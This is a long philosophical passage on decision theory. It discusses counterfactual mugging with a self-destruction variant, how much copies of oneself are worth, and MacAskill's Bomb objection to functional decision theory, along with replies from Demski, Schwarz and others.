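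Even if Bostrom is right about how many experiences there are, how much they are worth is a separate question. In the comments on his post, Dai asked whether people who keep one simulation believe in Unification, or think that two identical streams of experience aren't worth twice as much as one. Bostrom's example of the brain in pain is a strong reason to count a second torment in full, but it seems possible to do that and still think a second copy of a pleasant life adds little.

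The copies might also diverge. The 2010 comment doesn't specify whether their surroundings would match the agent's, and if they didn't, the copies would soon have different thoughts. One person who replied to the poll *what value extra copies* saw no value in copies that never diverge, because "They are me". Another reader liked the idea of copies who would do different things, because he would no longer have to wonder whether he could have been a good composer, but copies outside his light cone could never tell him.

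### Surviving as a copy, and creating a life

Some people would value a copy as a way of surviving. *Identity and the Copying of Minds* (Pruss, 2006) describes psychological theories of personal identity, which hold that you survive if someone copies your memories and personality into another brain, as long as the process destroys your own brain and nobody makes other copies. A hundred copies break the last condition, since they can't all be you if they are different people.

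The philosopher Derek Parfit thought this shouldn't worry us, because identity isn't what matters in survival. As *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* summarises his view, there are no facts about who you are beyond the physical and psychological ones. What matters is that somebody's mind continues yours, and all such successors count equally.

A follower of Parfit might gladly take the plain trade, perhaps even for a single copy, because his view implies that a successor can preserve what matters in survival. It doesn't follow that a hundred and one successors preserve a hundred and one times as much. If she values copies only as a means of survival, she has no single *c*, because a copy is worth up to 1 to her when she dies and nothing when she lives. The variant gives her copies only on heads, when she lives anyway. On tails she dies and nobody continues her, so she refuses.

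Other people would value the copies for their own sake, as they might value any new person. For them it matters that Omega would be creating the copies, whereas the simulated people in Dai's example already exist. Saving an existing life may be more important than starting a new one. Many people believe that we have a strong reason not to create someone whose life would be miserable, but no comparable reason to create someone because their life would be happy. In population ethics, this view is called the asymmetry. Someone who accepts it might be willing to die to save a hundred strangers and still put *c* at 0 for a hundred happy copies. If the copies might be miserable, her *c* is negative, because their possible misery counts against creating them and their possible happiness doesn't count in favour.

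This last result is also a common objection to the asymmetry, which seems to imply that people should never have children because any child has some chance of being miserable. Someone who rejects the asymmetry for this reason can give *c* a positive value, but she can still set it below 1, since she may think that creating a life only partly makes up for ending one. The usual explanation is that death cuts short plans and attachments that a person who doesn't exist yet can't have. That explanation applies poorly to copies, since each would begin with all the agent's plans and attachments. But unless Omega also copies the people the agent loves, each copy would be cut off from everyone it remembered loving. Its life may then be much worse than the original's, in which case *c* is below 1 even for an agent that counts everyone's welfare in full.

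### Causing, controlling and caring

So far, the copies' distance has mattered only because it cuts them off from other people. It might also seem to put them beyond the agent's responsibility. A thought experiment about whiteboards helps separate several ideas here.

A thought experiment places two copies of a deterministic agent in identical rooms, light-years apart. Each room has a whiteboard, and both copies see and hear the same things. If one copy wants a fish drawn on the other's whiteboard, it only has to draw one on its own. No signal passes between the rooms, so neither copy causes what the other draws. Yet each can get whatever it likes onto the other's whiteboard, which might be called a kind of control.

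Now suppose each copy can either take $1,000 for itself or send $1 million to the other. Under CDT, each copy should take the $1,000, because its choice can't affect what the other sends. But the copies are certain to choose alike, so the only possible results are $1,000 each or $1 million each. Even a completely selfish copy therefore has a good reason to send the money.

Some people prefer to say that a single decision procedure runs in both copies and determines what each does, so neither copy controls the other. This description makes the link between the copies less mysterious and shows how little two agents need to have in common. For example, two people who reason alike about a simple game may make the same move, even though they would never draw the same picture.

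In the self-destruction variant, the agent's choice is connected to the copies' existence only through Omega's prediction of that choice. The copies don't decide anything, and their resemblance to the agent isn't part of this connection. If Omega promised to create a hundred strangers or a hundred oak trees instead, the agent would have the same control over whether they existed. The resemblance matters only if it makes the agent care more about the copies.

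Distance doesn't seem to affect *c* directly either. An agent that valued copies less the further away they were would have to value a copy just inside its light cone more than one just outside, even if it would never meet either. Placing copies outside the light cone does remove other reasons for wanting them, such as company, help or having somebody to finish one's work at home.

### A coin that lands both ways

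Now suppose both results of the toss are real. In one version, two agents with identical histories live in regions too far apart to exchange signals, and the coin lands heads in one region and tails in the other. In a quantum version, the toss splits one agent into two, in branches of equal weight. Omega asks only the agent that sees tails to accept destruction, and it creates a hundred copies on the heads side if it predicts that this agent would accept. An older wiki statement of *Counterfactual Mugging* stipulates that nothing else in reality will change as a result of the agent's answer. That still holds here if "as a result" means "caused by", but the answer is now correlated with whether real copies are created, just as the near drawing is correlated with the distant one.

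The agent now learns where it is by seeing tails. *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation* (2015) discusses the view that this kind of information rules out no possible world, and so can't change how likely the agent thinks each world is. On a rival view, the agent updates on centred worlds (a possible world plus a position in it), and learning its position can change those probabilities. With a perfect Omega the dispute makes no difference, because the agent can infer from its own answer whether the copies exist. On either view, the heads side is still real after the agent sees tails.

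This changes EDT's advice. An EDT agent that has seen tails still takes accepting as evidence that Omega predicted acceptance, and that prediction is now evidence that a hundred copies exist. Leaving out the agent's survival on the heads side, which is the same either way, accepting is worth 100*c* and refusing is worth 1, so the agent accepts if *c* is above 0.01. If Omega makes mistakes, the threshold rises exactly as it does in the updateless calculation. The agent reaches these thresholds without giving any weight to a world that didn't happen.

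| Theory | Only tails happened | Both results happened |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | refuse | refuse |
| EDT | refuse | accept if *c* > 0.01 |
| UDT | accept if *c* > 0.01 | accept if *c* > 0.01 |

The advice of TDT and updateful FDT should change along with EDT's, since both theories also connect the agent's choice with Omega's prediction and went wrong only by dropping the heads branch. In the standard problem, if both results of the coin flip are real, the $10,000 goes to the agent in the heads branch. An EDT agent that has seen tails should pay if it values a dollar going to that agent at more than a cent of its own.

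EDT and UDT can still disagree if heads and tails aren't equally common. Suppose the coin lands tails in nine regions and heads in one. If an EDT agent accepts, it can expect the other eight agents that see tails to accept and die as well. If it values their lives as much as its own, it needs 100*c* > 9, or *c* > 0.09. UDT has the same threshold when the prior probability of heads is 1 in 10. But if the EDT agent values those eight only as much as Omega's copies, it needs 100*c* > 1 + 8*c*, so *c* only has to be above about 0.011.

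People may value copies in other quantum branches differently from copies in distant regions. *MWI, copies and probability* describes a grenade with a quantum detonator, which kills you instantly in one branch and gives you $100 in the other. Someone who says he places no value on copies he never interacts with should apparently welcome this deal, but few people would want the grenade. Dai suggested that many of us have three intuitions that can't all be right: we value copies of ourselves in other branches, we don't value copies that are merely far away, and we think we ought to value both kinds alike. He allowed that the third might be the one to give up, if human values are complicated enough to treat the two kinds differently.

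A critic replied that people would be just as afraid of a grenade that depended on an ordinary coin, with no copies involved, because they might be about to die and don't want to. This seems right, so we learn little from people refusing the grenade about how much they value other branches. Omega's question is a better test. The agent has already seen tails and knows which side it is on, so any value it still gives to the heads side is value it places on somebody else's life.

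A CDT agent refuses to pay however much it values the copies' lives, unless it thinks it might be Omega's simulation. The copies may well exist, but the agent can't change Omega's prediction, so they add the same amount to the value of paying and of refusing.

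## Is a theory refuted if it recommends certain death?

Updateless theories recommend that some agents accept destruction even though this improves nothing in the actual world. Many people would take such a recommendation as proof that the theory is wrong. The best-known argument of this kind is William MacAskill's argument against FDT in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), which uses a case called Bomb, where the agent can see exactly what will kill her.

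### A bomb in plain view

You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but you have to pay $100 to take it. A long-dead predictor simulated you to find out which box you would choose. If she predicted that you would take Right, she put a bomb in Left; otherwise she kept Left empty. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She left you a note explaining that she predicted Right and planted the bomb. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

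CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking Left, because if your algorithm output Left, the simulation would have done so too, the box would be empty, and you would save $100.

Suppose burning to death is as bad for you as losing *D* dollars. If your policy is to take Left even when you see a bomb there, you lose *D* with a probability of 10⁻²⁴ and otherwise lose nothing, whereas if your policy is to take Right, you almost always lose $100. Left is the better policy as long as *D* is below about $10²⁶, which is far more money than exists.

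MacAskill thinks this advice breaks a basic rule he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. When an agent knows the state of the world and the utility of each act, she should choose the act with the highest utility. He expects the objection that nobody is ever completely certain about the world, and answers that a similar rule would hold for near-certainty.

The rule also condemns paying Omega $100 after tails. Bomb therefore accuses FDT of the same fault that Nesov's problem does, but makes the consequences much harder to shrug off. (An agent who values what might have been, as Bradley and Stefánsson allow, could pay without breaking the rule, because the lost winnings affect how good tails is for her.)

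### A bet at very long odds

In the comments under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski answered that we should judge a choice by the probabilities that define the problem. By those probabilities, the odds are a trillion trillion to one that someone who would take Left does better than someone who would take Right. He compared complaining about the remaining case to calling a gamble irrational because it happened to lose.

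But a gambler who has lost a bet usually has nothing left to decide, while the person looking at the bomb can still take Right. She is more like a gambler who has lost and could leave without paying. Demski's comparison shows that the policy was a good bet, which MacAskill could grant, but it doesn't show that she must now carry out the policy and die.

MacAskill also doubted that the prior is the right standard. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tasted both and found you prefer hummus. He said that, judged by your prior, you should still choose avocado. Demski replied that the best policy by the prior is to eat whichever you turn out to like. This answers the sandwich example, because using the new information there has no downside. But in Bomb, a policy of taking Right when you see the bomb leads the predictor to plant it.

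Demski argues more generally that anyone who states a decision problem should have a reliable way of putting agents into it. We can then compare how well different agents do over the whole procedure. A critic who starts with the bomb already in the box leaves out most of that procedure. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) makes the related point that a decision problem starts to resemble a game against another player when predictors respond to what an agent would do in other circumstances. A good strategy for the game can then look irrational in the occasional branch where it goes badly.

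In *Functional Decision Theory* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that the rarity of the case is irrelevant, since the agent knows she is in it. The post also gives an example in which the loss isn't rare. A predictor puts everybody into a deep sleep and wakes you only if he predicts that, thirty years later, you will painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. He is right 99.9% of the time. Judged by the prior probabilities, being someone who would do it is the better policy unless losing the leg is nearly as bad as never waking. But thirty years later you are already awake, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be crazy to cut off your leg to make waking more likely.

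This seems a stronger objection than Bomb to any defence of FDT that relies on the long odds. People with the policy FDT recommends nearly always wake up and lose the leg. A defender of FDT has to say that they should go through with it, and can't add, as in Bomb, that this will almost never happen.

### Is she the one in the simulation?

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, posted in August 2025, accepts that an FDT agent takes Left but denies that she does so knowing she will burn. MacAskill's predictor works by simulation, and the simulated agent sees what the real one sees, so the agent can't tell whether she is real or simulated. If she is the simulation, taking Left leads the predictor to leave that box empty.

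The post explains this with a case called Identical Rooms. Omega tosses a coin and puts you to sleep in one of two indistinguishable rooms, depending on the result. When you wake, it offers you a box that contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking the box is worth $4,950 on average. Asking what you should do if the coin landed tails would be pointless, because you can't tell how it landed. According to the post, counterfactual mugging has the same structure if Omega simulates the agent.

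One reply supposed that the predictor studies your brain instead of simulating you. You then have no particular reason to think you are a simulation, yet FDT apparently still recommends Left. A defender of the theory agreed that FDT doesn't depend on the agent doubting that she is real. The post's argument can make Left easier to accept in MacAskill's original case, but it can't be the general reason for choosing Left.

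Another answer was that the note gives the agent eight possible policies instead of two, because she might find no note, a note predicting Left or a note predicting Right. If she does the opposite of whatever the note predicts, a predictor who always leaves an honest note will always be wrong about her, which contradicts the predictor's error rate. The commenter worked out a version in which notes are extremely rare but almost certainly honest. The best policy in that version is to take Left if there is no note, and Right if a note says there is a bomb in Left. On this analysis, MacAskill was wrong about what FDT recommends.

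*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) avoids the difficulty with the note by presenting a revised case, Bomb*, which has no note and doesn't mention simulation. Both boxes are transparent, and Omega predicts only what you would do if you saw a bomb in Left. Taking Right covers your living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. FDT still recommends Left, so its defenders can't blame the result on careless wording.

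Another question is whether a simulation would care. A commenter under MacAskill's post imagined a selfish person who reasons that taking Left makes no difference to her if she is the simulation, which is about to end anyway, and kills her if she is real, so she takes Right. Someone replied that even she would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. The first commenter agreed, but didn't know how to answer her if she said that she had made no such commitment. Bentham's Bulldog adds that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, in which case the chooser knows she is real. On LessWrong, a reader objected in the comments under *Functional Decision Theory* that an agent who could detect this difference might act on it, which would make the simulation a poor predictor of her choice.

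### Half the time instead of almost never

The self-destruction variant differs from these cases in how often the agent suffers and in who gains.

| | Bomb | Leg case | Self-destruction variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone with the recommended policy suffers the loss | 1 in 10²⁴ | 99.9% | 1 in 2 |
| Does this require a wrong prediction? | yes | no | no |
| What the policy gains | $100 | being awake | 100 copies |
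| Who benefits | the agent, when there is no bomb | the agent who later loses the leg | the copies, when the coin lands heads |

An accepter can't argue, as she could in Bomb, that she almost certainly won't have to die, because a perfectly reliable Omega asks half of all accepters to die. Demski's principle still applies. The variant specifies how agents come to face the choice, with a fair coin and an honest predictor, so an updateless agent can insist on counting both outcomes of the coin toss. The complaint about MacAskill's note doesn't apply, because Omega predicts the response to a single announcement. The argument from simulation applies only if Omega simulates the agent and the agent cares about copies.

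In Bomb, almost anyone would adopt the recommended policy in advance. People accept much larger risks than one in a trillion trillion to save much less than $100, for instance when they cross a road to a cheaper shop. The case is hard because this attractive policy can require an agent to choose certain death. In the variant, many people would reject the policy as well as the act, since the policy carries a one in two chance of death and its reward goes to others. UDT and FDT recommend destruction only to an agent that values the hundred copies together above its own life.

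The agent's concern for others makes the advice less bizarre than it first sounds, since we don't usually call people irrational for dying to save others they value more than themselves. But those people die for someone real, and if the coin lands tails, there are no copies. That concern explains why the agent would have liked the gamble beforehand, but MacAskill objects to paying after the agent has lost it.

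### Who does better, and by what measure?

Schwarz, who reviewed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, admits in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he can't prove from neutral premises that FDT's advice is wrong. He disputes the claim that FDT agents do better. Among people already facing blackmail, those who pay do better than those who don't, though FDT agents may do better over whole lives because people try to blackmail them less often. Replying to a reader, he granted that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but thought it fairer to compare how agents do in a wide range of problems, however those problems came about. He couldn't prove that this was the better test either.

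Whether Bomb counts against FDT depends on which agents we consider. Across the whole population, FDT agents save $100 and almost never die, but those who face a bomb burn. In the variant, half of all accepters die, so accepters do better across the population only if the copies count for enough.

Schwarz gives another example, Procreation, in which FDT recommends a sacrifice. You know that having children would make you miserable. You have reason to believe your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you probably wouldn't exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children, and you end up with a worse life than a CDT agent in your position.

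One reader objected that your father can't have faced quite the same choice, because his existence didn't depend on his own decision as yours depends on the theory's advice. If his existence depended on his own father's decision, the same question arises about the grandfather, and so on. Schwarz replied that he had claimed only that you have *reason to believe* the choices were the same. Another reader thought the comparison unfair, since a CDT agent who stays childless has a good life, while an FDT agent who does so might never have been born. This reader seems to concede Schwarz's point about people who already exist.

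He also suggests that changing what agents care about could produce the behaviour FDT's defenders want. Under CDT, a proud man who would rather be ruined than give in to a blackmailer can refuse to pay. Caring about others can similarly lead a CDT agent to die for them, but it can't lead the agent to accept Omega's offer after tails, because no copies will result. To accept, the agent would have to value something else above its life, such as honouring a bargain it would have made.

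### Must one go through with a good plan?

MacAskill suspects that FDT's defenders are answering a different question from everyone else. The standard that makes an act right may differ from the best procedure for choosing acts. In chess, for example, a player wins by checkmate, but the best way to win is to follow rules of thumb, such as keeping the queen back early in the game. MacAskill proposes applying CDT separately to everything, including acts and the sort of person one is. Taking Right would then be the correct act, even if it was better to be the sort of person who takes Left.

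Philosophers were arguing about this long before FDT. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire offers to pay you for intending now to drink a toxin later. The toxin will make you ill, and he pays for the intention alone, so when the time comes you have nothing to gain by drinking it. But if you can foresee that you won't drink it, it is hard to see how you could intend to. David Gauthier, whose *Morals by Agreement* Schwarz compares to FDT, held that an act can be rational because it comes from a disposition it was rational to have. Edward McClennen defended "resolute choice", the view that it is rational to carry out a good plan even when doing so has become harmful. Parfit accepted that it could be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally, but didn't conclude that the later act was rational. Some people call this "rational irrationality". MacAskill dislikes the phrase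 because it suggests that one thing is both rational and irrational, when the disposition is rational and the act isn't.

Demski doesn't think separating the levels settles anything, because CDT and EDT agents would still often choose to become FDT agents. He holds that the best procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should take the best acts. A LessWrong reader who preferred EDT considered it wishful thinking to expect the true theory of rationality to be consistent over time. Another reader pointed out that people arguing for FDT often don't allow a CDT agent to bind itself but do allow it to "decide to follow FDT", which would bind it just as well.

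*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* tries to end the dispute by treating FDT as a theory of commitment. Before meeting any predictor, a person resolves always to do what it would have been good to commit to. She can then choose to burn to death in Bomb* out of loyalty to her past self, while agreeing that the choice is irrational. In the post's story, she reaches for the other box and stops because she would hate herself for taking it. But if she would rather die than live with having broken her word, she is much like Schwarz's proud man, and CDT could recommend the same choice.

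One of Nesov's readers thought that counterfactual mugging was the toxin puzzle again, with being a certain sort of person in place of having an intention. But someone who successfully intended to drink the toxin already has the money when she must drink it, and may feel that she owes something in return. So may the person who woke up because she would cut off her leg. An agent that accepts destruction on tails has received nothing and never will. Resolute choice can still require it to accept if it adopted the plan to do so before the toss, but it has only that plan to be loyal to. If the offer takes the agent by surprise, it has no such plan to be loyal to either.

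### Murder, the Hubble volume and insanity

Nesov's readers were testing the theory with higher stakes ten years before Bomb. In the comments under *Counterfactual Mugging*, one reader imagined that Omega might have explained how to build a friendly artificial intelligence if the coin had landed the other way, but now wants you to murder 15 people. In another reader's version, Omega would have filled ten Hubble volumes, regions about as large as the universe we can observe, with everything humanity would want on reflection. It now asks you to blow up this one, ending humanity for good. The commenter admitted that this was morbid, but said you should be glad Omega had offered such an excellent deal.

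One participant said he would murder the 15 people, "of course", but noted that trusting Omega with stakes this high was a big assumption. Another thought raising the stakes this way didn't work at all, because you are more likely to have gone insane than to have received such an offer from Omega.

The reply was to imagine a world where everybody knows about Omega and has long seen it keep such promises, so that believing in it is no sign of madness. One person found the dilemma much less uncomfortable when he pictured other people facing it too, and concluded that some of what had felt like an ethical constraint was a social one. Others called the appeal to insanity a dodge. They said that if meeting Omega is less likely than going mad, that is already true when it asks for $100, and they didn't see why 15 lives should make the difference.

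The arithmetic partly supports them. It is the same as for Leong's doubt about the updateless calculation, with the prior chance that the game is genuine in place of the chance that the calculation is correct. The limit depends only on the ratio of gain to loss, so raising both in proportion doesn't make doubt more important.

But the chance that the game is genuine depends on what Omega asks for. A person who becomes convinced that some being wants her to die, or to kill others, is far more likely to be ill or deceived than to have met an honest predictor. She should refuse and get help, and an updateless theory gives her the same advice, because the chance that the game is genuine is then practically zero. Doubt about the predictor also matters in Bomb. If there is even a one in a million chance that the predictor plants a bomb whatever it predicts, taking Left is the better policy only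 if burning to death is less bad than losing $100 million.

None of this answers the objection in the hypothetical case, where the agent's beliefs about Omega are correct by stipulation, but it may weaken the intuition that critics rely on. People who recoil from taking Left, or from accepting destruction, may not really believe the stipulations, and their horror may be a sensible response to the situation they would actually be in. That can't be the whole explanation, since many people also refuse to pay $100 when the worst they have to fear is being cheated.
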